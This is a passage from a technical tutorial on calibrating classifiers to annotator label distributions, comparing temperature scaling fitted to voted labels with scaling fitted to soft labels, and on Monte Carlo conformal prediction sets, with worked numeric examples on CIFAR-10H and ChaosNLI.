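*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to one-hot labels with temperatures fitted to vote fractions, for nine combinations of model and dataset. The one-hot temperature gave a worse soft Brier score in all nine, by an average of 0.003 on CIFAR-10H and 0.079 on ChaosNLI. Some of the ChaosNLI gap may come from a difference in fitting data, because Dogah fitted the one-hot temperature on a separate validation set and the vote-fraction temperature on half of the ChaosNLI test pairs.

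### Total variation is not a proper scoring rule

Baan and colleagues list it as an advantage of DistCE that it is a proper scoring rule. We can check this with a single sampled label. The total variation distance between the forecast q and a one-hot label for class y is 1 − q_y, so its expected value is

1 − Σₖ πₖ qₖ

For the comment, the correct forecast has an expected distance of 0.54, the forecast (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) has 0.47, and (1, 0, 0) has 0.40. Putting all the probability on the most likely label always minimizes the expected distance, so the rule is improper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) give the two-class version of this result in *Properization*. The same flaw affects the overlap measure from the section on training, which equals one minus the total variation distance.

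The claim does hold in a weaker sense, because if we know π(x) exactly, the distance is zero only for the correct forecast. In practice we have vote fractions, which vary around π(x), so we need a measure whose average over that variation is lowest when the forecast equals π(x). *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses a simulated counterexample to show that absolute distance lacks this property, while squared distance and KL divergence have it.

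The next table shows the average total variation distance between three forecasts for the comment and the vote fractions of randomly chosen readers.

| Readers | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), correct | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

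Three readers are enough for the correct forecast to score better here, but inputs that people disagree about less need more. Suppose 90% of people choose the first of two classes. With five votes, the correct forecast of 0.9 has a larger average distance from the observed vote shares (0.12) than a forecast of 1 does (0.10).

The Jensen–Shannon distance has the same bias. In the 90% example with five votes, it averages 0.17 for the correct forecast and 0.12 for the certain one. This bias may explain why Wang and colleagues found that, on MNLI pairs with only five votes each, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.055 to 0.014 but increased the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.190 to 0.220. They suspected that five votes were too few to measure the distance accurately, and the calculation above supports this.

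### Why a perfect classifier has a positive distance

Even the correct forecast has an average distance of 0.15 from the votes of ten annotators. A DistCE of 0.2 on a dataset with ten votes per input could therefore be mostly sampling error. DistCE values from datasets with different numbers of annotators aren't comparable, because the same classifier will have a lower DistCE on the dataset with more votes per input.

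With squared distance, we can calculate the contribution of sampling error exactly. If m readers vote independently, the average soft Brier score against their vote fractions is

Σₖ (qₖ − πₖ)² + (1 − Σₖ πₖ²) / m

For the comment, this is 0.065 + 0.54/m, or 0.119 with ten readers. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it doesn't favour one classifier over another. If each input has at least two votes, we can estimate this term from them as (1 − the sum of the squared vote fractions) / (m − 1). Votes of 6, 3 and 1 give 0.54 / 9 = 0.06. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the average score removes the bias.

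Sampling error also adds the same average amount to KL divergence whatever the forecast, 0.37 with three readers and 0.11 with ten. This makes the soft Brier score and KL divergence safer than total variation for comparing classifiers when each input has few votes. Total variation is still easier to interpret when each input has fifty or a hundred votes.

### Held-out annotators as a baseline

Another remedy is to compare the classifier with people. This involves splitting each input's annotators into two groups, then measuring how far the first group's vote fractions and the classifier's predictions each are from the second group's vote fractions. The distance between the groups measures how well one group of annotators predicts another.

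*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses the total variation distance between groups of annotators as a baseline. With fine-grained labels, this distance averaged 0.45 over ten random splits. The distance from the annotators was 0.49 for an ensemble of language models, 0.57 for GPT-5, and 0.75 for a randomised baseline. The ensemble's distance was large, but only slightly larger than the distance between groups of annotators. With broader categories, the distance was 0.19 between people and 0.32 for the ensemble, so the models had more room to improve.

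The held-out votes must not overlap with the votes in the baseline. Baan and colleagues built two human baselines by sampling 20 of each pair's 100 votes, and scored both baselines against all 100. Because the 20 votes are a fifth of the 100, every distance is exactly 20% smaller than it would be against the other 80. This difference is too small to overturn their finding that RoBERTa's errors are much larger than those of a 20-person panel, with or without temperature scaling.

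A classifier that matches the human baseline can still improve, because the baseline includes sampling error from two groups of people, while the classifier's score includes it from only one. For the comment, two groups of ten readers are about 0.22 apart on average, but the correct forecast is only 0.15 from either group. With squared distance, the average distance between a perfect forecast and a group is exactly half the average distance between two groups of that size.

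We can also use the squared distance to express a classifier's error as a number of annotators. For the comment, the vote fractions of m annotators have an average squared error of 0.54/m. The forecast (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) has a squared error of 0.065, so it is about as accurate as the vote fractions of eight annotators.

The number of people needed for a good baseline depends on the inputs. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) compared sentence-similarity ratings from two rounds of annotators and found that four annotators gave an adequate distribution for uncontroversial pairs but not for contested ones.

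A classifier that predicts held-out annotators' labels well may still be wrong about a hidden fact, such as whether a lesion is cancerous. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that recalibrating towards annotator agreement can worsen calibration to the true label. It proposes an ECE that corrects for estimated annotator error rates.

### The lowest achievable error

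Label distributions also limit how accurate a classifier can be on sampled labels. The best guess for the comment is "civil", which is wrong for four readers in ten. Averaging 1 − maxₖ πₖ(x) over all inputs gives the lowest achievable error rate, known as the Bayes error. With two classes, the Bayes error is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), where η(x) is the probability of the first class. On the platform where half the comments seem civil to everyone and the other half seem civil to one reader in five, the Bayes error is (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1.

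On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the majority label gets about 75% of the votes on average, so no classifier can match a randomly chosen annotator much more than 75% of the time. RoBERTa's 74% accuracy measures agreement with the majority label, which can reach 100%, so the 75% limit does not apply to it.

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) studies how to estimate the lowest possible error in two-class problems from votes. Using vote fractions in place of η, the probability that a person would choose a given label, gives an estimate that is too low on average. If 60% of people would choose a label, the lowest possible error on that input is 0.40, but the average estimate is 0.24 with three votes, 0.30 with five and 0.35 with ten. With one vote per input, the estimate is always zero.

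The shortfall on an input is provably at most η(1 − η) / (|2η − 1| · m). This bound shrinks quickly as m grows, unless people are almost evenly split. Near an even split, a second bound, √(π/(2m)) with π = 3.14…, is tighter. For CIFAR-10H, with its classes grouped into animals and everything else and about 50 votes per image, the average shortfall is at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with 56 points under the previous bound.

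The CIFAR-10H estimate was nevertheless too high. It exceeded the 0.05% test error of an existing image classifier, and a classifier can beat the true minimum error only by luck on a finite test set. This happened because the two figures refer to different labels. The original CIFAR-10 labels come from searches for full-size pictures, while the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions. Their vote fractions therefore limit only how well a classifier can predict another annotator's choice.

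To correct for such a mismatch, Ushio and colleagues use one label per input from the target source, here the original CIFAR-10 label. They sort the inputs by vote fraction and apply isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that fits those labels with the smallest squared error. For each fitted probability p, they take the smaller of p and 1 − p, and they average these values over the inputs. This estimate converges to the true minimum if the vote fractions rank the inputs in the same order as the target probabilities, even if the fractions themselves are wrong.

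Without that ordering, calibrated probabilities aren't enough to estimate the lowest achievable error. If two equally common classes are perfectly separable, that error is zero, but a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and gives an estimate of 0.5.

The true minimum error is unknown for real datasets, so Ushio and colleagues tested the methods by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimates rose by the right amount. Isotonic regression was among the best methods on most datasets. Sorting the vote fractions into bins was less dependable. With 25 bins on a dataset of clothing images, the estimated minimum error was well above the error of a network they had trained.

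## Recalibrating a trained classifier with label distributions

If a team has a classifier trained on voted labels and no budget to train another, it can still correct the classifier's probabilities by fitting a small adjustment to the logits. This requires a calibration set of labelled inputs that the classifier was not trained on. The adjustment moves the probabilities towards the kind of label in the calibration set, so the choice between voted labels and label distributions matters as much here as in training.

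### How temperature scaling works

The simplest adjustment, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between the logits and flattens the forecast, while a temperature below 1 sharpens it. The comment's logits of 2.77, 1.10 and 0 give (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) at T = 1. They give (0.594, 0.257, 0.149) at T = 2 and (0.962, 0.034, 0.004) at T = 0.5. The procedure has three steps:

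1. Run the trained classifier on the calibration set and store the logits.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the calibration labels, leaving the classifier's weights alone.
3. Divide the logits of every new input by that T.

Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

Guo and colleagues, who proposed the method, say it is needed because networks keep growing more confident after they already classify nearly all their training inputs correctly. In one of their runs, on photographs in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the log loss on the same test images got worse. The calibration set has to be separate from the training set because the network is almost always right on its training inputs, so a temperature fitted to them would be far too low.

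### Why voted labels give too low a temperature

Suppose a classifier labels comments as either "civil" or "not civil". For one comment, its logits are 2 and 0, so it gives "civil" a probability of 0.88, but only 70% of readers would call the comment civil.

| Temperature | Probability of "civil" | Log loss, one-hot target (1, 0) | Log loss, soft target (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1.218 |
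| 1 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.727 |
| 2.36 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.513 | 0.633 |

With the soft target, the best forecast for "civil" is 0.7. Solving 1 / (1 + exp(−2/T)) = 0.7 gives 2/T = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so T = 2.36. The one-hot target has no best temperature, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero.

In a real calibration set, the vote sometimes differs from the classifier's prediction, which keeps the temperature above zero. Suppose 1,000 comments all have logits of 2 and 0. The vote agrees with the classifier on 90% of them, and on average 70% of readers do. The best temperature is then 2 / log(0.9/0.1) = 0.91 for the voted labels and still 2.36 for the label distributions. Scaling to the votes therefore makes the classifier slightly more confident, even though its confidence should drop considerably.

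Tao and colleagues prove a version of this for a calibration set that includes a group of ambiguous inputs. If the classifier predicts the voted label for every input in the group, and its confidence is higher than the share of annotators who chose that label, these inputs lower the temperature when it is fitted to voted labels and raise it when it is fitted to soft labels.

They demonstrate the effect on artificial data with three clusters of points. Annotators agree completely about the two outer clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% choose one class and 30% another, so the voted label is always the first. They trained a small network on the voted labels and calibrated it on voted labels too, which gave a temperature of 0.62. Calibration lowered the ECE against voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against sampled labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large,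 a classifier that gave every voted label a probability of 1 would have a sampled-label ECE of about 10% (a third of the points times 30%), so scaling moved the network most of the way to complete certainty.

Two other standard methods did the same. Platt scaling, which multiplies each logit by a fitted number and adds another, ended with a sampled-label ECE of 9.70%. Histogram binning, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with the frequency observed there, ended at 9.65%.

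The error is largest on the most contested inputs. After scaling to the votes on CIFAR-10H, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and the share of annotators who chose its label was about 2% for the clearest images and 18% for the most ambiguous. Tao and colleagues prove that this gap can't shrink as entropy rises, provided that the majority's share falls as entropy rises and the classifier's confidence is unrelated to entropy. They add that the result would be stronger if the classifier were less confident on contested inputs. That seems backwards, because lower confidence on those inputs would bring the classifier closer to the annotators.

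### Methods for the labels at hand

If the calibration set has full label distributions, the smallest change is to keep a single temperature and fit it with the soft-label cross-entropy. More flexible methods fit more parameters with the same loss.

Vector scaling gives each class its own temperature. For the three-label comment, a temperature of 1.55 for "civil" and 1 for "rude" turns (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which no single temperature can do. But vector scaling applies the same temperatures to every other comment.

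Dirichlet scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old logits plus a constant. With K classes, this requires fitting K² + K parameters, which is 12 for three classes and 110 for ten. It can learn, for example, that people often answer "horse" when the classifier gives "deer" a fairly high probability. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to adding imaginary votes.

Ushio and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct vote fractions. It can also recalibrate a classifier by mapping the classifier's confidence to the average share of annotators who chose the label it predicted. It can correct a distortion of any shape as long as higher confidence still goes with higher agreement, but Tao and colleagues' version adjusts only the probability of the top label.

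If the dataset has one annotation per input, from a randomly chosen annotator, ordinary temperature scaling on those labels is enough. Among the 1,000 comments above, about 700 single labels would match the classifier's prediction, and the best temperature would again be close to 2.36. Each label is a noisy estimate of its comment's label distribution, but the temperature depends only on the average across comments. The range within one standard error would be 1.9 to 3.1 with 100 comments and 2.28 to 2.45 with 5,000. Sampled labels could also replace distributions in vector or Dirichlet scaling, but those methods have more parameters and would need more labels.

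A project that has only voted labels can use label-smooth temperature scaling, a method by Tao and colleagues that softens those labels by an amount estimated from the classifier's confidence.

### Results on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Tao and colleagues fitted each method on half of the annotated inputs and tested it on the other half. They used two image classifiers for CIFAR-10H (ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) and two language models for ChaosNLI. The table gives the ECE against sampled labels, in percent.

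| Method | Calibration labels | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature | Votes | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet | Votes | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Label-smooth temperature | Votes | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |
| Temperature | One annotation each | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Temperature | Distributions | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
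| Vector | Distributions | 1.35 | 0.92 | 3.46 | 3.91 |
| Isotonic | Distributions | 0.72 | 0.91 | 2.65 | 2.15 |
| Dirichlet | Distributions | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |

For ResNet-50, changing the labels from votes to distributions raised the temperature from 2.03 to 3.18 and cut the ECE by about two thirds. Using one annotation per image worked just as well. Over five repetitions with different draws of the annotations, the ECE was always close to 1.53%, and the temperature varied by about 0.04.

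On ChaosNLI, fitting to single annotations gave a slightly lower ECE than fitting to full distributions. Tao and colleagues suggest that single annotations may act as a form of regularisation (a restraint on overfitting). Chance is a more likely explanation, because fitting only one number leaves little room to overfit, and the ECE of voted-label scaling varied by more than half a point between random splits of that dataset.

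More flexible scaling didn't make up for fitting to the wrong labels, since Dirichlet scaling on votes had a higher ECE than a single temperature on votes in all four columns. On CIFAR-10H, the sampled-label ECE of voted-label scaling also rose as Tao and colleagues increased the number of annotations per image. This fits the way voting works, because a vote of one annotation is simply a sampled label, and larger votes sharpen the target.

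ECE is a poor basis for choosing a method because it evaluates only the top label. Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE for ResNet-50 and DeBERTa, but its Brier scores on ChaosNLI were worse than those of a temperature fitted to votes (0.549 against 0.537 for RoBERTa). Dirichlet scaling on distributions had the best or nearly the best Brier score and log loss for all four classifiers, so it is a reasonable default when distributions are available.

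Switching from the voted to the soft temperature lowered the Brier score by only 0.002 for ResNet-50 and 0.017 for RoBERTa. The switch mostly improved average confidence and improved the forecasts for individual inputs much less.

Dogah found much larger Brier gaps on ChaosNLI, averaging 0.079. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same pairs, whereas Dogah fitted the one-hot temperature on separate data and chose the soft temperature to minimise the Brier score. The soft temperature was higher in all nine of Dogah's tests, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Isotonic regression had similar Brier gaps.

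Dogah also concludes that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is thin. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the gap rose from 0.045 for the smallest model to 0.053 for the largest. On the MNLI part it fell from 0.134 to 0.074, which Dogah sets aside because the models were only 50–53% accurate, close to chance. But the largest model was only 53.4% accurate on the SNLI part, just below the 53.7% chance rate that Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) list for that part in *Distributed NLI*.

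Zhou and colleagues had fitted temperatures to ChaosNLI distributions five years earlier, and their comparison is cleaner because it uses the same 100 pairs for both kinds of label. On the MNLI part, RoBERTa's KL divergence from the votes was 0.80 before scaling. It fell to 0.37 when they fitted the temperature to majority labels and to 0.19 when they fitted it to label distributions. Fitting to the distributions of only ten pairs worked almost as well as using all 100. On the part of ChaosNLI that wasn't selected for disagreement, where people mostly agree, majority labels did about as well as distributions (0.163 and 0.162).

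One result seems to conflict with this. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained several classifiers on emotion labels for Reddit comments and then fitted temperatures to the majority labels. For their own method, the fitted temperature was 2.0, and scaling cut the voted-label ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but raised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions and the annotators' votes from 0.490 to 0.528. For three standard methods trained on soft labels, the temperature was about 0.7 and the divergence fell, for example from 0.527 to 0.470. They conclude that calibration to the majority label and calibration to the annotators' votes are independent.

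The small number of annotations may be a simpler explanation. Each comment had only three to five, spread over 28 emotions, and with so few votes, measures of this kind favour overconfident forecasts. Sharpening the forecasts lowered the divergence and flattening them raised it in every case reported, which could have happened even if the flatter forecasts were closer to the true label distributions.

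### Inferring disagreement from the classifier's confidence

For each example in the calibration set, label-smooth temperature scaling computes the total probability that the uncalibrated classifier gives to labels other than the voted one. It averages these totals to get ε, applies ordinary label smoothing with α = ε to the voted labels, and fits one temperature to the smoothed targets.

Fixing ε in advance instead of estimating it from the classifier can worsen calibration. On CIFAR-10H, a fixed ε of 0.1 gave ResNet-50 an ECE of 7.44%, worse than no smoothing, because people disagree about most of the images less than an ε of 0.1 implies. Using a separate ε for each class made almost no difference. Setting ε for each input from the entropy of the classifier's prediction worked well for RoBERTa (3.17% ECE) but poorly for DeBERTa (8.58%).

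The method assumes that the classifier's uncertainty about the votes is about as large as the annotators' disagreement, which need not be true. For the 1,000 comments with logits of 2 and 0, where the vote matches the classifier's prediction on 90%, ε is 0.195 and the fitted temperature is 1.31. If 70% of readers agree with the classifier on average, the right temperature is 2.36, so the method corrects too little. If readers are unanimous about every comment, the right temperature is 0.91, so the method flattens forecasts that needed sharpening. The logits and votes are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these can distinguish them.

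The assumption is weakest for the classifiers that most need correcting. A classifier that matches every vote with a confidence near 1 has an ε near zero, so the method reduces to ordinary scaling on votes. A classifier that makes many mistakes has a large ε even if annotators always agree.

The method chose temperatures above the soft ones for both ChaosNLI models (4.40 instead of 3.41 for RoBERTa, and 6.15 instead of 5.28 for DeBERTa), although their ECE remained low. It failed most clearly on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs in eight diagnostic classes. For the image network ViT-S/16, it chose a temperature of 3.98 instead of the soft temperature of 2.68. This lowered the ECE only from 17.04% to 15.49%, while the soft temperature lowered it to 7.10%. On DermaMNIST, a set of much smaller skin images, the method lowered another network's ECE from 22.3% to 5.1%, matching the result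 with the soft temperature.

Tao and colleagues simulated annotators for the skin-image tests instead of having dermatologists label the images. They used nine per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. For ISIC 2019, they drew the answers from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. If an image had a recorded diagnosis of melanoma, for example, each simulated annotator had a 73% chance of answering "melanoma" and a 14% chance of answering "mole", regardless of how typical the lesion looked.

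The simulation therefore contains disagreement between classes but no images that are more ambiguous than others of their class. This probably favours Dirichlet scaling, which can learn such a table. The results support the claim that votes are the wrong calibration target when annotators disagree at these rates, but they can't show whether any of the methods would identify the lesions on which real dermatologists disagree. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and suggest chest X-ray collections with several radiologists' readings per image as a better test.

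### What one temperature cannot repair

A temperature multiplies the log-odds between every pair of labels by the same factor, 1/T, so it can't change the order of the labels or lower one label's probability without affecting the others. For the comment with the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the best temperature is about 1.80, which gives (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). The KL divergence drops from 0.105 to 0.011, but the probability of "rude" is still too low, and that of "threatening" has gone from too low to too high.

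Zhou and colleagues found the same side effect on real sentences. In one pair, a professor began her career as a judge's clerk, and the statement was that this benefited her career. The annotators split 33/66/1 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. The rescaled forecast was (0.31, 0.59, 0.10), close for the first two labels but too high for contradiction, which almost nobody chose. A better temperature would not have helped overall. Even one fitted to the test pairs themselves left a KL divergence of 0.187 on the MNLI part, compared with an estimated 0.038 for a group of people.

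A single temperature also gives inputs with the same logits the same probabilities. If 90% of readers call one comment civil and 50% call another civil, but both have logits of 2 and 0, a temperature of 2.36 gives each a 0.7 probability of being civil. That is wrong for both comments, even though the ECE against sampled labels is zero. With two classes, changing the temperature can't change which inputs the classifier treats as most ambiguous, because the input with the smallest difference between its logits has the highest entropy at every temperature. This helps to explain why temperature scaling barely improved the entropy correlation in Kohli's experiment.

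The strongest theoretical result on these limits is in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023). The paper studies networks that have memorised their training labels and stay confident near those training examples. Where two classes overlap, such a network is nearly certain of whichever label the closest training example has. The paper proves that even a temperature fitted to the true label distribution leaves a large error, and that with many heavily overlapping classes the scaled predictions are little better than guessing.

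For example, suppose there are ten classes and people split evenly between "deer" and "horse", while the network has a high logit for "deer" and equal logits for the other nine classes. The best temperature gives "deer" 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly, so "horse" gets only 0.056, the same as "truck". The KL divergence is 1.10, and with a thousand classes it would be 3.45. The ECE against sampled labels is again zero, so this theorem is consistent with the low ECE in Tao and colleagues' experiments.

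The theorem assumes that the network gives roughly equal logits to all the labels it rejects. A network that has learned that deer resemble horses would do better. Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are less convincing than their proof. On artificial data with two heavily overlapping classes, they report a test log loss of 3.7 to 4.3 after temperature scaling. A very high temperature would give both classes a probability of one half and a loss of 0.693, so the fitted temperatures were probably far from optimal.

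Using a different temperature for each input could in principle distinguish contested comments from clear ones. Uma and colleagues trained networks on soft labels, with a second component that predicts a temperature from each input. They conclude that the approach is suitable when classes overlap, but not when annotators are biased. On outdoor photographs, where "tall building" and "inside city" can both be true, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.3%. On Arabic tweets labelled for misogyny by three annotators with different political views, cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution worsened from 0.586 to 0.636.

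These results have little bearing on ordinary temperature scaling, which is applied after training and can't change accuracy. The conclusion about bias is also based on one dataset with 145 test tweets, and the method did worse on CIFAR-10H too, where the disagreement comes mostly from blurry images. A temperature fitted after training depends only on how many annotators choose each label, whatever their reasons.

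Tao and colleagues tested a version, applied after training, that predicts each input's temperature from features of its logits, such as the gap between the top two probabilities. It had a higher sampled-label ECE than a single temperature in all eight tests. But they fitted it only to voted labels, so it remains open whether it would do better with label distributions.

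## Prediction sets that cover the labels annotators would give

Even after recalibration, a classifier's probabilities can be wrong for individual inputs. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities unchanged to build a set of labels, called a prediction set. For the comment with the forecast (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the set might be {civil, rude}. The user picks an error rate α, say 0.1, and the set contains the label of a new input with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any classifier, although a bad one produces larger sets. As with calibration, the meaning of the guarantee depends on what counts as the label.

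### Split conformal prediction

A widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps part of the labelled data out of training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps, which for a classifier are:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and keep the other part as a calibration set of n inputs.
2. Score each calibration input by the probability that the classifier gives to its recorded label.
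3. Sort the scores and take the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest as the threshold τ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
4. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least τ.

(The textbook puts a minus sign in front of the probability, so that high scores mark unusual labels. The sets are the same.)

With nine calibration comments and α = 0.2, the rank is ⌊0.2 × 10⌋ = 2, so τ is the second smallest score. If that score is 0.12, the set for our comment is {civil, rude}. If α(n + 1) is below 1, the rank is zero and the set must contain every label. A 95% guarantee therefore requires at least 19 calibration inputs.

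The guarantee also holds for any other score, but a poor choice can make the sets too large to be useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input, with their labels, are equally likely to arrive in any order. Drawing all of them at random from the same pool ensures this. Exchangeability fails if the calibration inputs are last year's comments and people have started to write differently since.

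Under exchangeability, the score of the new comment's own label is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with the nine calibration scores. The set misses the label only if this score is below the second smallest calibration score, which makes it the lowest or second lowest of the ten. The chance of that is 2/10, so coverage is 80%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

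That probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, so coverage with any one calibration set can be lower. At α = 0.2, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is 12 percentage points when each set has nine inputs and 1.3 points when each has 999. Because the probability is also an average over inputs, the prediction sets can cover nearly every label on clear comments and far fewer on contested ones.

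### What goes wrong with voted labels

The guarantee applies to the kind of label used for calibration. Calibrating on majority votes guarantees voted coverage, the chance that the prediction set contains the majority label. Calibrating on sampled labels guarantees aggregated coverage, the chance that the prediction set contains a label sampled from π(x). For one input, aggregated coverage is the total probability that π(x) gives to the labels in the prediction set. For our comment, {civil} covers 60% of readers' labels and {civil, rude} covers 90%.

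Suppose every input has the label distribution (0.7, 0.3) and the classifier predicts exactly that. The majority vote of a large panel is always the first label, so every calibration score is 0.7, the threshold is 0.7, and every set contains only the first label. Voted coverage is then 100%, but aggregated coverage is only 70%, even if the user asked for 90%. Since the classifier's predictions are exact, the shortfall comes entirely from the calibration labels.

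With sampled labels, about 30% of the calibration scores would be 0.3. For α = 0.1 and a reasonably large calibration set, the threshold would then be 0.3 and every set would contain both labels. Coverage would be 100% instead of the requested 90%, because no set of labels for such an input has coverage between 70% and 100%.

A set that contains the voted label covers the labels of at least the annotators who chose it, so the shortfall in coverage is small when annotators nearly always agree. Stutz and colleagues accept that voted labels do little harm on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

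### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

For ambiguous inputs, Stutz and colleagues propose Monte Carlo conformal prediction. It replaces the vote with several labels drawn from the label distribution of each calibration input:

1. Draw m labels for each of the n calibration inputs, for example from its vote fractions.
2. Score every drawn label by the classifier's probability for it, which gives mn scores.
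3. Pool the scores and take the (⌊αm(n + 1)⌋ − m + 1)-th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least the threshold.

Here is an example with nine comments, two draws per comment and α = 0.2.

| Comment | Score of the voted label | Score of the first draw | Score of the second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
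| 3 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

With the voted labels, the threshold is 0.62, the second smallest of nine scores. Our comment's forecast is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), so its set is {civil}, which covers 60% of readers. With the sampled labels, the rank is ⌊0.2 × 2 × 10⌋ − 2 + 1 = 3. The three smallest of the 18 scores are 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12, so the threshold is 0.12 and the set is {civil, rude}, which covers 90% of readers.

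The formula gives a slightly lower threshold than simply scaling the rank, which would turn the second smallest of nine scores into the fourth smallest of 18, because the two scores from one comment are not independent. With ten draws per comment the difference is larger, since the formula gives the 11th smallest of 90 scores and simple scaling gives the 20th. With 999 comments and ten draws each, the difference is negligible (1,991st against 2,000th of 9,990). Stutz and colleagues found that the threshold from simple scaling also reached the target on average in their main experiment, but they did not prove that it always does.

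Taking more draws doesn't make up for having too few inputs. If α(n + 1) is below 1, the rank is zero or negative for every m, so the set contains every label.

The method also doesn't require accurate label distributions. A label drawn at random from three votes is the label of a randomly chosen annotator, so the guarantee for the next annotator's label holds with three votes per comment as well as with fifty. Smoothing the vote fractions first would invalidate this argument, because some of the drawn labels would be ones that no annotator gave.

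If an input has only one label, that label can serve as the draw. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) uses Monte Carlo calibration where several labels are available and the single label elsewhere. This is safe as long as the single label comes from one annotator rather than a vote.

### One draw or several

With m = 1, the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction on sampled labels, so the 1 − α guarantee follows directly. But the result depends on which labels are drawn. In the table, the first draw alone gives a threshold of 0.07 and the set {civil, rude}, while the second alone gives 0.26 and the set {civil}. The guarantee averages over draws, but a platform that calibrates once uses the threshold from a single draw.

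Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, measured this effect in a simulation. They study grouped data, such as pupils within classrooms, and treat several labels for one input as a special case. With 50 calibration groups of five numerical observations and a target of 80%, average coverage was close to the target whether they used one observation per group (80.5%) or all five (81.3%). But the standard deviation of coverage across trials, calculated from their reported standard errors, was about 5.6 percentage points with one observation and 3.1 with five. Stutz and colleagues found the same benefit from extra draws, especially with small calibration sets. Some variation always remains because the calibration inputs are a random sample.

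### Where the factor of two comes from

For m of 2 or more, Stutz and colleagues prove only that coverage is at least 1 − 2α, so a user who asks for 90% gets a guarantee of 80%. Their proof uses p-values. For one draw, the p-value of a candidate label is

p = (number of calibration scores at or below the candidate's score + 1) / (n + 1)

and the set contains every label with p above α. This is another way of writing the threshold rule. "Rude" has a probability of 0.15 for our comment. In the first draw, two scores are at or below 0.15, so p = 3/10. In the second draw there is one, so p = 2/10. The average is 0.25, which is above 0.2, so "rude" is in the set. For "threatening" the p-values are 0.2 and 0.1, with an average of 0.15, so it stays out. Comparing the average p-value with α always gives the same set as the pooled threshold.

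For the label we want to cover, each p-value is at most α with probability at most α. The average of several p-values can lack this property. Suppose α = 0.1 and we have two p-values. In 20% of cases, the first is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2, and the second is 0.2 minus the first. In the other 80%, both are uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1. Each p-value is valid by itself, but their average is exactly 0.1 in 20% of cases, so the prediction set misses the label twice as often as α allows.

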